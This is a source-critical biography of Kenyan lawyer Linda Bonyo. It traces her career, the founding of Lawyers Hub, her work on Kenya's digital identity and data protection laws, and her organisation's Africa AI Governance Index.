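# Linda Bonyo: Kenyan Lawyer and Founder of Lawyers Hub

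## Legal training, early practice and the founding of Lawyers Hub, to 2018

Linda Bonyo is a Kenyan lawyer who works on the rules for artificial intelligence and data in Africa. She is an advocate of the High Court of Kenya, which means she may practise and appear in the country's courts, and she founded and runs Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi organisation that works on law and technology. She is known outside Kenya mainly for the Africa Law Tech Festival, an annual conference she started in 2020, and the Africa AI Policy Lab, the research programme behind a 2026 index of how all 54 African states govern AI. She has also served on expert groups of the African Union, the United Nations and the World Economic Forum. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Linda Bonyo*, she is a Technology and Human Rights Fellow there for 2026–27.

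There is little evidence about Bonyo's first years as a lawyer. Most of it comes from speaker biographies and short profiles, which usually rely on information from their subject. Other sources include an email she signed, a dated directory entry, and news reports on what other people in Lagos and Nairobi were building at the time.

### Qualifying as an advocate

A Kenyan advocate normally starts with a law degree. Under the *Advocates Act* (1989), published by Kenya Law, the graduate must then complete up to eighteen months of further instruction, including pupillage with a practising advocate, and pass the Council of Legal Education's examinations. Graduates usually train through the Kenya School of Law, which describes twelve months of classes and six of pupillage in *Advocates Training Program*. Students take nine subjects, including civil litigation, conveyancing and professional ethics.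 They need at least 50% overall on a project, an oral examination and a written examination, and must complete the pupillage satisfactorily.

The candidate then petitions the Chief Justice, and the registrar displays notice of the petition for a month. The Council and the Law Society of Kenya may both speak at the hearing. If the Chief Justice finds the candidate qualified and morally fit, the candidate takes an oath and signs the Roll of Advocates. An advocate on the Roll who practises without a certificate for the current year commits an offence, as the Judiciary of Kenya explains in *Advocates*.

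There is little reason to doubt that Bonyo is a licensed lawyer. Harvard Kennedy School describes her as a licensed attorney in good standing, and the World Economic Forum's *Linda Bonyo* and the *Linda Bonyo* page of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also call her licensed. Where she studied is less certain. Harvard, the IAPP and Stanford Law School's *Linda Bonyo*, a 2020 speaker biography, name no university. Only me.sh's *Linda Bonyo*, an automated profile that cites no sources, names one. It lists a Bachelor of Laws from Moi University, a public university in western Kenya, followed by the Kenya School of Law.

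Bonyo probably attended the Kenya School of Law, even without the evidence from me.sh. In *Tech Shows the Way*, an interview for the legal news site Africa Legal, Waguma described her as "born, bred and schooled in Kenya", and candidates who train in Kenya ordinarily pass through the School. Her attendance at Moi University remains unconfirmed because it has no similar support.

The biographies from Harvard, Stanford and the IAPP don't give the year of Bonyo's admission, but it can be estimated from an email she sent to a Kenyan technology policy mailing list. The email, *This Friday : A Public Discussion on the Huduma Bill*, invited members to discuss a digital identity bill that the government had recently published. It is undated, but the bill is from 2019. Bonyo signed it as an advocate, a commissioner for oaths and a notary public. Kenyan law allows lawyers to become notaries, who certify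 documents for use abroad, only after five years of practice immediately before they apply. If the email dates from 2019, she had been practising since about 2014 at the latest.

### Jobs from 2010 to 2014

The only source for what she did before that is *Africa* (Koba, 2022), a short profile on the news site We Are Tech Africa. According to the profile, she began her career in 2010 at the CRADLE Child Rights Foundation, though her role there is not given. By this account, she became legal director that same year in the ombudsman's office of Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, which handles complaints against the university. From 2013 to 2014 she worked as a governance and policy lawyer for Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation.

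Koba's profile gives no end date for the university post, lists nothing between 2010 and 2013, and does not specify which of Transparency International's offices employed her. Legal director is also a senior title for someone in the first year of a career. It may be accurate, since a small office can have a director with no staff, but only the university's files would settle the question. Koba also gets at least one legal point wrong, calling Bonyo an attorney "at the Supreme court of Kenya" when the Kenyan title is advocate of the High Court.

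None of the Harvard, Stanford and IAPP biographies lists these jobs. The Benchmark, in a profile from about 2024, says she started in commercial and immigration law, which fits Koba's version only if the writer was counting from her move into private practice. The dates are specific enough that they probably came from Bonyo or a CV, and nothing contradicts them outright, so they are best taken as her own account. By that account, she began her career in public-interest work on children's rights, complaints and corruption, before she had private clients.

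### The immigration practice

Koba then lists her as an immigration lawyer at the law firm Bonyo & Co from 2014 to 2017. The start date fits what her notary's title implies. The end date is harder to accept because it suggests a clean switch from one career to another in the year when, by most accounts, she founded Lawyers Hub.

Bonyo was practising immigration law until at least 2020. An email she wrote and an interview she gave both support this, and together they outweigh the one line in a later profile that has her stopping earlier. The email, about the Huduma Bill, was sent two years after the supposed end of her immigration work, but its signature still read "Immigration & Tech Law Practitioners" beneath her title at Lawyers Hub. Her Skype name and one of the two websites she listed also advertised an immigration lawyer, and the disclaimer named a firm, Bonyo Mwongela & Company Advocates.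 Waguma's interview, conducted during the Covid-19 pandemic, describes Bonyo as a partner in that firm and gives immigration law as its speciality.

Koba's date may still record something real. Bonyo & Co could have become Bonyo Mwongela & Company around 2017, when a partner joined, so that the entry marks the end of a firm's name. That is a guess from the names alone, and no source explains how the two firms relate. (Bonyo Law, the technology law firm she runs today, belongs to a later period.)

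The new organisation also offered immigration services. A copy of its website from November 2025, hosted outside its own domain, shows Lawyers Hub still selling help with work permits for employees and investors, passes for dependants and students, and applications for permanent residence. It also offered to help Kenyans regain citizenship they had lost before 27 August 2010 by taking another nationality. Much of this work concerns whether the state recognises a person and with which document, which helps explain the subjects Lawyers Hub took up first.

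### The turn to technology

Bonyo told Waguma that she had originally wanted to be an economist. Having ended up in law, she did not want a boring life, and technology looked glamorous and interesting. She began learning to code in 2011, which by Koba's dates was a year after she joined the ombudsman's office and six years before she founded Lawyers Hub. She soon realised that she was no "full-on computer geek", but she remained interested in technology.

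The Benchmark gives a more practical motive. According to its profile, she saw the limits of traditional legal practice as the world went digital, feared they would hold back her career, and noticed that few lawyers were experts in the law of new technologies. The profile does not quote her on any of this. Both accounts also date from after Lawyers Hub had succeeded, so hindsight may make her path look more direct than it was. Still, the two are compatible, since a long-standing interest explains why she chose technology, and worry about her prospects would explain why she acted on it when she did.

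### What Lawyers Hub was at the start

Legal technology means software and services that change how legal work is done or how people get legal help. Kenya had a few such products and services by 2017. That year, Business Daily reported on Uwakili, an online service founded by the advocate Angela Wanjohi, which sold wills, tenancy agreements and contracts for domestic workers. Uwakili could produce a signed employment contract in minutes, compared with at least seven days by the ordinary route. Since launching in April, it had registered 1,000 customers and processed about 350 documents. M-Haki, which started in June 2016, gave legal advice by text message. Bailoutbuddy, a mobile app, worked like insurance and guaranteed bail to drivers who committed traffic offences.

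Most Kenyans lived in the countryside while lawyers clustered in the towns, and legal help cost more than the average person could pay, as Nairobi Business Monthly observed in *Tech and the lawyer of the future* (2018). Startups trying to meet this need had trouble raising capital and also had to follow the profession's rules. Faith Waigwa, then vice president of the Law Society of Kenya, told Business Daily that online legal services still had to charge according to the official order on advocates' fees.

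Lawyers Hub joined this scene as a meeting place, and no early description mentions a software product of its own. Stanford Law School's biography says it was originally called "Lawyers innovation Hub" and was meant to support technology startups and bring lawyers and technologists together. Koba treats the Lawyers Innovation Hub as a separate venture that Bonyo created alongside Lawyers Hub, but Stanford's version is earlier and simpler, and probably right. Waguma described a community space where lawyers could explore new technology and improve their digital skills, with better access to justice as the aim. In *Lawyers Hub Kenya*, an undated listing on VC4A, a platform for African startups, the organisation added the commercial aim of improving "the business of law". AfriLabs, a network of African innovation centres, calls it a co-creation space focused on jobs, skills and young people,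 and says most of its funding comes from sources in Africa and America.

Lawyers Hub gave lawyers training and a community, and gave startups some form of legal support. There are no membership figures for the first two years, no list of startups and no programme of courses, so the extent of either is unknown. By 2025 Lawyers Hub was offering startups legal advice on a cheap subscription, an extension of its startup law accelerator, but no source shows that either service existed at the beginning.

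The most concrete evidence of Lawyers Hub's early priorities is *Lawyers Hub Kenya*, its entry in the Grassroots Justice Network's international directory of organisations that work on access to justice. The entry lists citizenship and identification, labour and employment, and women's rights as areas of focus, and describes an "organisation working towards access to justice on citizenship rights". It may have changed since Lawyers Hub joined the network in April 2018, but its emphasis is much closer to Bonyo's immigration practice than to contract software.

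Little in that entry concerns digital policy, the field Bonyo later became known for. Legal technology provides tools for lawyers and their clients. Digital policy covers the laws and government policies on what companies and governments may do with data, digital identity, online services, AI and other technology. By 2020, Stanford's biography described Lawyers Hub as offering policy alternatives to African governments, and The Benchmark includes the promotion of digital policy in its account of the founding. The directory entry suggests that access to justice came first. By the time of her Huduma Bill email, Bonyo was describing a community whose work on legal technology "ultimately impacts tech policy", so the organisation seems to have been partway between the two fields.

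### The founding date

Most accounts date the founding of Lawyers Hub to 2017. Stanford's biography and Waguma's interview with Bonyo give that year, as do Koba's 2022 profile and *Lawyers Hub Supports Legaltech Innovation in Kenya* (Koba, 2023), though two articles by one writer are hardly independent sources. Only The Benchmark gives 2018, but the same article, written around 2024, credits Bonyo with seven years of work through Lawyers Hub, which would put the founding in 2017.

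The directory indicates that Lawyers Hub was able to join an international network by April 2018, so if it was founded that year, it was founded in the first four months. Both dates could be right if it began as an informal group in 2017 and registered in 2018. But 2017 is better supported, because Bonyo herself gives that date and the article that gives 2018 is inconsistent. Still, every source for 2017 dates from 2020 or later and probably relies on Bonyo's account. A registration certificate would be better evidence than any of these sources.

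### Was it Africa's first legal technology hub?

Stanford's biography calls Lawyers Hub "the first legaltech hub in Africa" to support technology startups and collaboration between law and technology. The me.sh profile repeats the claim in a broader form. Neither compares Lawyers Hub with other hubs, although there was an obvious comparison to make.

HiiL, a non-profit in The Hague that funds and trains startups working on access to justice, opened a similar hub before Bonyo did. In March 2016 Techpoint Africa (2016) reported the launch of HiiL's Innovating Justice Hub for West Africa, a working space where entrepreneurs and technologists could meet and develop solutions to legal problems. The hub was already incubating DIYLaw, a Nigerian legal startup that had won a HiiL competition in 2015. Disrupt Africa (2016) placed the hub in Lagos. Even if Bonyo opened hers on the first day of 2017,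 HiiL's hub preceded it by more than nine months and had the same combination of law, technology and support for startups that Stanford's biography presents as new.

HiiL was also active in Nairobi. Techpoint Africa reported that HiiL's agents had spent the previous year finding and supporting justice startups at iHub and Nailab, two of the city's technology hubs, to prepare for an East African hub. In April 2016 HiiL and Strathmore Law School held an event in Nairobi to gauge the region's readiness. Evelyne Wangui, HiiL's agent for East Africa, said then that technology had "largely" left out the justice sector, especially in Africa, but by 2017 HiiL's annual competition was drawing 95 applications from Kenya alone. In 2018 HiiL and the Dutch foreign ministry brought a conference on justice innovation to Nairobi. The partners named by Techweez (2018) included another local group, Nairobi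 Legal Hackers, whose founding date is unclear.

The claim is wrong as stated, but a narrower one might hold. Bonyo was a practising Kenyan advocate organising other lawyers, and hers may have been the first African hub of that kind, since HiiL was a European institute looking for startups to fund. It may also have been the first legal technology hub in Kenya, if HiiL's East African hub had not opened by 2017. Nobody has published a comparison that would establish either claim.

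## From legal technology to digital policy, 2018 to 2023

In 2019 Lawyers Hub moved from helping lawyers use technology to debating the laws that govern it. The shift began that July in response to two Kenyan bills, one on digital identity and one on data protection.

Bonyo later explained the change in The Influence Industry Project's *Interview with Linda Bonyo and Catherine Muya*. In 2010, when Kenya was adopting a new constitution, her job was to teach communities about their rights under it. She traced the founding of Lawyers Hub to the constitution's provisions on privacy and public participation. At first she and her colleagues thought they could simply work on legal innovation and make lawyers' work easier, but they came to realise that "we can't exist in a vacuum" and that they had to deal with how people vote and how society protects them.

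This account is more public-spirited than the one she gave Waguma, in which technology looked glamorous and law dull. She was speaking to a project that studies data and elections, which may have influenced what she stressed. But the account fits Koba's dates, which put her at a children's rights organisation in 2010.

She also made the practical argument that many members of Kenya's parliament are lawyers, so teaching lawyers how technology works reaches some of the people who write the rules. Technologists often discovered that a privacy law applied to their product only after they had finished it. Muya, who had recently left law school, added that Kenyan legal education included little about technology and that young lawyers had to learn it after qualifying.

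### The Huduma Bill 2019

In 2018 the Kenyan government announced Huduma Namba, a plan to give each resident a single digital identity number, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2020). Each person would also get a biometric card. A master database, the National Integrated Identity Management System, would become the "single source of truth" on Kenyans. In spring 2019 officials ran a 45-day mass enrolment. Everyone living in Kenya, including children, had to register, but registering required a birth certificate or identity card, and some people had neither.

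The Huduma Bill came out that July, after the government had already collected people's details. *Huduma Bill 2019 Proposes Mandatory New Identity Issuance* (Abuya, 2019) reported that the bill would make the new identity mandatory and tie it to all government services. The interior ministry argued that some of the registration laws dated from before independence in 1963 and needed consolidating, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Matiang'i Gives Kenyans a Chance to Change Controversial Huduma Bill 2019* (2019). *Governing ID*, a study of the scheme by the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, accepted more efficient public services and a single registration law as legitimate purposes for the bill.

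Critics objected that registration was compulsory and came too soon. Winnie Kamau reported for the news site Talk Africa that Kenyans without a Huduma Namba would lose access to services the constitution entitled them to. One critic she quoted wanted a data protection law in place first and cited an email breach at the foreign ministry as a sign that the government could not yet secure the data it held.

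Bonyo sent her invitation to discuss the bill on Wednesday 24 July 2019, according to a reply on the same mailing list, so the meeting was due on Friday the 26th, five days before the ministry's own public forum. She and her co-host Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, were to hold what she promised would be a "sober, candid and impartial discussion" of the bill and of international practice on digital identity. At least one host had doubts about the bill, since Kamau names Alice Munyua, who worked on African policy at Mozilla, among those who questioned it. There seems to be no published account of what the participants concluded.

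### The hackathons and the alternative bill

The next step was a series of policy hackathons, short public workshops where participants draft or redraft a law. The first known one ran on 13 and 14 September 2019, according to the event listing *Nanyuki Policy Hackathon on Huduma Bill 2019 & Digital ID* (2019). A two-day hackathon followed a week later at Lake Hub, an innovation centre in the western city of Kisumu, as advertised in *Kisumu Policy Hackathon on Huduma Bill 2019 & Digital ID* (2019). Moi University's law school held a session on the second day of the Kisumu event, listed as *Eldoret Policy Hackathon on Huduma Bill 2019* (2019). All three listings invited people to "re-imagine" Kenya's digital identity laws by measuring the bill against global standards.

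The IAPP's biography of Bonyo credits her with developing "an alternative Digital Identity Bill" through policy hackathons across the country. The subject, format and timing match so closely that these were very probably her workshops. Three towns are few for hackathons described as "countrywide", though there may have been others. None of the three was in the north or on the coast, and people from Kenya's border communities are among those who have most trouble getting identity documents.

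Bonyo received money and expertise from abroad. She told Waguma that Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, the American philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, were supporting her work on principles for good identity documents and a model law for digital ID. The model law may be the alternative bill under another name, or a version for use outside Kenya. Without a published text of either, it is impossible to tell which of the government's clauses her participants rejected and what they wanted instead.

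The government's bill never became law. Ministers appear to have dropped it in favour of civil registration regulations, which the executive could issue without a debate in Parliament. They made these regulations under the new Data Protection Act, which critics had wanted as a check on Huduma Namba. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, the High Court ruled in 2020 that the scheme could go ahead only once data protection safeguards were in place.

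A new Huduma Bill reached Parliament on 15 December 2021. A group of civil society organisations argued in ARTICLE 19's *Kenya joint memorandum asks for Huduma Bill to fully protect rights* that the bill still did not meet the court's requirements. They wanted every Kenyan to be able to get a birth certificate and identity card before the scheme went any further. On 21 February 2022 campaigners petitioned legislators to withdraw the bill, and Bridget Andere of the digital rights group Access Now warned that it would worsen exclusion.

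It is unclear how the 2021 bill ended, but the government moved on to another scheme. By May 2023 activists were asking it not to rush a new personal identifier, according to Biometric Update's *Activists urge Kenya not to repeat mistakes of Huduma Namba*. The successor was eventually named Maisha Namba, and *A Model Governance Framework Analysis of Kenya's Maisha Namba* (Galpin, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examined it for a university legal clinic. There is no sign that any of these measures used text from Bonyo's alternative bill. Her bill may have influenced the debate, but that would be hard to show without knowing what was in it.

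### Her case for digital identity

Bonyo did not oppose digital identity. In her interview with Waguma, she described it as a way into the economy: "Once we can prove who you are, we can do better payments." She said a person might need only a card, not a bank account, and wondered whether this could be what stateless people in Kenya and elsewhere in Africa needed.

She worried that a digital system would carry over the faults of the paper one. Muya explained that a young Kenyan from a border community may have to go through "vetting", in which officials check the applicant's origins before issuing an identity card. Muya got her own card in about a month, but vetting can take years. Until it ends, the applicant can't register a SIM card, and if a neighbour registers one for them, the mobile money account is also in the neighbour's name.

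Bonyo also looked at how the lack of identity papers affected people online. Email providers had started verifying accounts by sending a code to a phone number. A stateless person has to borrow someone else's number, which gives its owner some control over the account. She had also learned of South Sudanese people in Kenya who buried relatives at home because a cemetery would not accept the dead without identity papers.

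She proposed separating the functions of identity so that a person without papers could still use certain services, as she said immigrants without legal status can in the United States. A mandatory number tied to all government services does the opposite. Her two positions are therefore consistent only if the government fixes access to basic documents before it makes a digital number compulsory, which is the order the civil society groups asked for in 2022.

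She was more speculative about motives. She told The Influence Industry Project that "whoever controls the data controls the elections", and that the government wanted Huduma Namba to centralise records then scattered among the tax authority, the lands office and other agencies. She suspected that politicians would use such data to work out how many votes they needed to steal. The best evidence in the conversation came from Muya, who had found herself registered as a member of the ruling Jubilee Party without joining it. She thought this was probably because her name marked her as Kikuyu. Her experience is a good reason to distrust parties with personal data, but neither woman offered evidence that anyone used Huduma Namba to manipulate a vote.

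### The Data Protection Act

The Data Protection Act 2019 gave Kenyans rights over personal data held by companies and public bodies, including the right to see it, correct it and object to its use, and created a commissioner to enforce those rights. Bonyo often gets some credit for the Act. In July 2023, Legal IT Insider's *TechCrunch features Kenya’s Lawyers Hub as it “gains traction”*, a short notice about a feature published by the technology news site TechCrunch, praised her "contribution" to the Act.

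A National Assembly committee advertised on 11 July 2019 for comments on the Data Protection Bill and received sixteen memoranda. Lawyers Hub sent one of them and then met the committee to discuss it, as the National Assembly of Kenya's *Report on the Consideration of the Data Protection Bill, 2019* (2019) shows. Mozilla, Google Kenya and Amnesty International also made submissions, as did the taskforce that had drafted the bill, which the committee listed separately from Lawyers Hub.

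This is stronger evidence than exists for most of Bonyo's policy work in these years, because it dates from the time and comes from the institution she was trying to influence. It shows that her organisation took part in the consultation. Crediting her with shaping the law would require evidence that the committee changed a clause at Lawyers Hub's request.

Her later comments on the Act were mixed. In an interview published in September 2022, Bonyo said Kenya had borrowed much of its early data law from Britain and India, and she questioned whether the country had the infrastructure for companies to store their data locally. She also disliked the plan to ease data transfers to African states that had joined the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, because fewer than ten had done so. The interview probably took place about a year before it was published,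 since she spoke of a "looming" internet shutdown in Zambia, which voted in August 2021. The government had not yet published the Act's general regulations at that point.

Elections complicated her view of local storage. By her account, when the opposition demanded access to the election servers in 2017, officials replied that the servers were in France. The new civil registration rules would keep such data in Kenya. "Is it safe? Is it reliable? We have no idea," she said. She also worried about enforcement, because African authorities tended to jail offenders where a European regulator would fine them, and many Kenyans could not afford a fine either. Muya's main concern was the cost of registration and compliance for small businesses.

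Lawyers Hub continued to monitor the Act after it took effect. In *Data Privacy Day 2022* (2022), Lawyers Hub reviewed the work of the data protection commissioner, who had taken office about a year after the Act passed.

### Work beyond Kenya

Bonyo thought African countries consumed American platforms and European policy. She said American privacy law dealt with companies, European law protected the individual user, and China's approach, which she believed Kenya had copied in its cybersecurity rules, protected the government. She wanted African states to weigh these interests for themselves and not accept a law because a donor had paid for it.

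Her objection is awkward because two American organisations funded her own digital identity work. But she did not object to all foreign help. She asked for technical support for African lawyers, journalists and technologists, and complained that donors preferred to visit villages and take pictures. The difference between the help she wanted and the help she opposed depends on who decides what the law should contain. The terms of her grants might settle this for her own work, but they are not public.

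Her early work outside Kenya was on innovation policy. According to *Linda Bonyo*, a speaker biography from the Africa Tech Summit, she helped i4Policy, a group that promotes innovation policy in Africa, draft the first Africa Innovation Policy Manifesto for the African Union. She also advised on Senegal's startup law. The summit's biography lists the World Bank and the African Development Bank as supporters of the Senegalese work, while the IAPP's biography lists Mozilla and the Omidyar Network as partners for startup laws in Kenya and Senegal. All four may have paid for different parts. She was a consultant in both accounts, neither of which specifies the provisions she wrote.

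The African Union's Data Policy Framework, the most important of these projects, gives member states common guidance on governing data, including when it may cross borders. According to the IAPP, Bonyo supported the drafting in 2021 as a consultant on data governance and digital identity for the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa. The World Economic Forum says she served on the framework's technical committee, and Harvard Kennedy School says she contributed to the framework. One role could have been part of the other. All three descriptions come from biographies, so an African Union list of the committee's members would be better evidence.

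The IAPP's biography also lists digital identity work in Botswana, Somalia, Ethiopia and the Nigerian state of Kaduna; legal drafting for the digital trade protocol of Africa's free trade agreement; and a paper on whether central bank digital currencies could ease African debt. It gives no dates for most of this work. The range is wide for someone who was also running an organisation, so some of these assignments were probably short.

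### The festival and its figures

Lawyers Hub held its first Africa Law Tech Festival in 2020. The programme combined a training academy, a legal hackathon, a digital rights concert and a conference at which officials and campaigners worked on policy together. Bonyo told Waguma that she wanted the two groups to feel that "we don't have to fight". In 2022 the organisers also took the festival to Paris, Brussels and Berlin.

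Accounts of the festival's size differ. Stanford Law School's biography gives over 1,000 attendees from more than 20 African countries in 2020, and Koba repeated those numbers two years later. The IAPP's biography gives the number of African countries as more than 36. The Benchmark reported over 2,500 professionals from more than 40 countries at the fifth festival, in 2024.

Growth could explain most of this. The IAPP's wording could cover every festival from 2020 to 2022, in which case it does not contradict the figure of 20 countries for the first year. The Benchmark also mentions policymakers from over 20 African countries, a narrower group that is easy to mistake for the total. None of the sources explains whether the 2020 figure includes people who watched online, which matters a good deal for an event in the first year of the pandemic. All the numbers probably came from Lawyers Hub,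 and none is supported by a registration list or an outside count.

APC, an international network of organisations that work on internet access and rights, gives a much larger figure, saying that Lawyers Hub and its partners have "impacted 28,000 leaders" in 41 countries. This presumably counts people reached through training, online events and publications, since it cannot be festival attendance, and "impacted" could include people who only opened an email.

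Alongside the festival, the organisation set up the Africa Digital Policy Institute to teach the subjects that Muya had missed at law school, published a journal on law and technology, and ran an accelerator that helped startups comply with regulation and prepare to raise money. Its policy work became better known, but Lawyers Hub also continued to work on legal technology. Its *State of Legal Tech in Africa 2022-2023 Report* examined how courts, law firms and legal aid providers used new tools, and an earlier edition had called for specialised support for legal startups.

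### Awards and lists, 2020 to 2022

Bonyo's best-documented honour from this period is the Good ID award for privacy. She won it in November 2020, with the London campaign group Privacy International as runner-up, according to Biometric Update's *Good ID awards digital identity efforts of Kenya’s Lawyers Hub* (2020). Experts and Good ID's editorial board drew up the shortlist, and more than 2,500 members of the public voted. The organisers praised her policy engagement, advocacy and "strategic litigation", though the article does not name a case.

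Good ID was an Omidyar Network initiative, as Biometric Update's *Voting open for digital identity excellence with #GoodID, MIT Solve 2021 awards* (2021) shows, so Bonyo won a prize from a programme of one of her funders. This makes the award weaker evidence of outside recognition, although the public vote gave the result some independence.

Two biographies of Bonyo, one from Harvard and one from re:publica, a Berlin conference where she spoke in 2022, list her as a 2020 fellow of TechWomen, a US State Department exchange programme for women in technology. The programme has not publicly confirmed this, but there is no particular reason to doubt it.

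Most Influential People of African Descent (MIPAD) also included Bonyo in a 2022 list. Harvard's biography says MIPAD named her one of the 100 most influential "at the UN General Assembly", which makes the honour sound like a United Nations award. MIPAD (2023) describes itself as a civil society initiative in support of a UN decade for people of African descent, and it sells past and current honourees an annual subscription to "amplify" their recognition. According to African Media Agency's *MIPAD Honors Outstanding Achievers of African Descent at Recognition Week 2022* (2022), MIPAD scheduled that year's ceremony for 2 October in New York, after the General Assembly had opened. MIPAD had two lists of 100 that year, one for people under 40 and one for law and justice, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *Ajomale-McWord makes list of UN most influential people of African descent*, whose headline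 also wrongly attributes the honour to the UN.

Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West, included Bonyo in the RoW100, its list of 100 people in technology. Harvard's biography gets this honour wrong too, saying that the news company Semafor named her in its "Rest of the World Awards" in 2022. Pulse Nigeria's *Meet the 20 African business leaders* lists Bonyo among the Africans chosen by Rest of World's reporters and editors. Koba credited her with the RoW100 on 1 June 2022, more than four months before Semafor began publishing. Somebody probably misremembered the publication's name as the name of a prize.

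### The Real Facebook Oversight Board

Bonyo is also a member of the Real Facebook Oversight Board. The Citizens, a campaigning organisation founded by the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr, assembled the group in 2020 from academics, lawyers, journalists and civil rights campaigners who thought Facebook needed outside regulation. It is separate from the company's own Oversight Board and has no power to decide whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, which is the official board's role, as Meta's *Oversight Board facts* explains.

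The Citizens' *The Real Facebook Oversight Board* lists her as a member, alongside the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The group wanted Facebook to demote hate and disinformation, restore outside researchers' access, and invest as much in moderating other languages as it did in English. The demand about languages was relevant to Kenya, where many people post in Swahili. It also fit Bonyo's complaint that African legislators lacked "the muscle" to hold large technology companies to account. The group's page does not describe what she did as a member.

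## AI policy work and international posts, 2023 to 2026

Until about 2023, AI was one of several subjects at Lawyers Hub. re:publica's biography of Bonyo lists it second of seven, between data protection and intellectual property. By about 2024, her biography on OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy website, described Lawyers Hub as an organisation "working on Artificial Intelligence Policy in Africa".

Lawyers Hub moved into AI policy gradually. One episode of its *The Africa Law Tech Podcast*, recorded at Mozilla's festival in 2022, is a discussion of African AI policy. Another, closer to the organisation's original work, is a guide to saving time in legal practice with ChatGPT. In December 2023 a United Nations advisory body published an interim report on governing AI. Lawyers Hub then invited members of a Kenyan mailing list to a discussion of Africa's response, in a notice headed *UN Interim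 Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

### The Africa AI Policy Lab

Bonyo founded the Africa AI Policy Lab, according to the World Economic Forum, and runs it as a programme of Lawyers Hub. Harvard Kennedy School says the Lab aims to help African nations become "rule-makers in global AI governance". The Lab publishes research, and Lawyers Hub trains people to work on AI policy.

The Lab existed by August 2024, when it published Lawyers Hub's *5 Years of AI Regulation in Africa* with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy. Bonyo edited the report with Risper Onyango and Dickson Ogugu. It covers policy from 2019 to 2024 in Africa's eastern, southern and western regional blocs. The editors wanted AI policy to reflect African ethical values, and thought that rules from richer countries should provide only a structure. They also warned that weak governance and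 ethnic, tribal and religious divisions would worsen any harm from AI.

The report is sometimes inconsistent with its own advice. Much of the 2021 entry in its history of AI in Africa is about Build Back Better, President Biden's spending plan for the United States. The report also repeats a prediction that AI could double a country's economic growth rate by 2035, without naming the study or discussing whether the result would hold in Africa.

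Lawyers Hub started a monthly review of AI policy in September 2024. The first issue covered the Nigerian Bar Association's guidelines for lawyers who use AI, and talks between Nigeria and the United States on a governance framework for Africa (Lawyers Hub, 2024).

At a summit in Nairobi in May 2026, Lawyers Hub launched a report on cooperation between Africa and Europe, with the French state's development agency as its partner, according to TechTrendsKE's *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa's Growing Influence in AI Policy* (2026). The proposals included a $200 million fund to build African governments' capacity to govern AI, and a research consortium led by African scientists, according to iAfrica (2026). Lawyers Hub also objected to "data colonialism", which Vellum's *The AI Scramble* describes as a pattern in which foreign companies store, process and profit from data that Africans generate.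 Bonyo had earlier criticised African states for accepting laws because donors paid for them. Her own organisation's report had a European government agency as a partner, although its proposals would give African institutions more money and control.

### How the index works

The Lab's largest project is the Africa AI Governance Index 2026. Lawyers Hub launched it in Geneva in July 2026 at its Africa AI Governance Summit, held alongside a UN meeting on AI governance. Its announcement, *Bridging the Gap* (2026), outlines the method.

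The researchers started from the African Union's AI strategy, the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, and African ethical traditions such as Ubuntu, which holds that people depend on one another for their humanity. They then scored each of Africa's 54 states on 80 indicators. Each of the 4,320 scores links to evidence. The indicators fall under eight weighted pillars, including "Strategy & Vision" and "Implementation & Impact".

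Lawyers Hub credits the work to 97 Africa AI Policy Fellows, whom it describes as academics, lawyers and technologists working in their home countries. That would average about 45 scores per fellow.

If the overall score is a weighted average of the pillar scores, as is usual, a country's position depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, a country that scored 70 out of 100 for strategy, 20 for implementation and 40 for each of the other six pillars would get 41.25 overall. It would get 46.5 if strategy counted for 25%, implementation for 5% and the other pillars for the remaining 70%, but 36.5 if the weights for strategy and implementation were swapped.

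The African AI Governance Index, a Ghanaian project announced in February 2026, has a confusingly similar name and also has 80 indicators and eight pillars. It assigns 15% each to strategy and to regulation, according to Kessben Online. Graphic Online's *New AI governance platform seeks to map Africa's digital future* lists strategy and vision as one pillar and implementation impact as another. The two teams may have worked from a common template, but the similarities don't prove a connection, and the Ghanaian weights don't show what weights Lawyers Hub used.

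### What Lawyers Hub found

The main finding is that African governments are writing AI strategies faster than they are funding them. Every region scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation. About 15 states had adopted a national AI framework and 24 more were drafting one, but few had a protected budget, an independent regulator or a way to measure progress. Lawyers Hub concluded that the next phase should focus on budgets and staff rather than more documents.

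The count of strategies is about right. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026) lists 17 countries with strategies as of April 2026, counting Zimbabwe's two entries as one. It also lists Lesotho as still developing a strategy, so 16 would be defensible.

*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) also independently supports the wider finding. It scored twenty countries on a twelve-point scale covering funding, institutions, law and monitoring. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring to it.

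The second finding concerns workers who label data for AI models to learn from or moderate online content. Lawyers Hub found that no national AI strategy it assessed explicitly dealt with conditions in data labelling or platform work. Scores across the continent were also close to the bottom for bias audits, assessments of an algorithm's likely effects, and measures to protect workers whose jobs AI changes.

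A single strategy with a section on data labellers would disprove the claim about their conditions. But the claim covers only strategies, and ordinary employment law may still protect some of these workers. Lawyers Hub wants states to ratify a convention on platform work that the International Labour Organization adopted on 12 June 2026. The convention binds only the states that ratify it.

Lawyers Hub concludes that most African states can't control their own computing power, data infrastructure and AI rules individually, and will have to do so through their regions. Africa has 18% of the world's people but under 1% of its data-centre capacity, and most of that capacity is in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco. Lawyers Hub suggests that North Africa build on the large computing projects in Morocco and Egypt, West Africa on its binding regional data law, and East Africa on its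 ministers' 2026 declaration on AI.

The case for sharing expensive infrastructure is strong, since a small country may never need its own large data centre. The scores can't establish the rest of the argument, because they measure states and every region has the same gap between plans and delivery. Regional bodies also depend on their members for money and enforcement. To show that these bodies would do better, Lawyers Hub would need examples of regional programmes that succeeded where national ones failed.

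### How reliable the scores are

Researchers who live in a country know its languages and institutions, and may find documents that a team abroad would miss. They may also be too generous to their own government, or too harsh, and some may depend on it for work. One fellow may give a 3 where another would give a 4, so two countries' scores could differ only because different fellows scored them.

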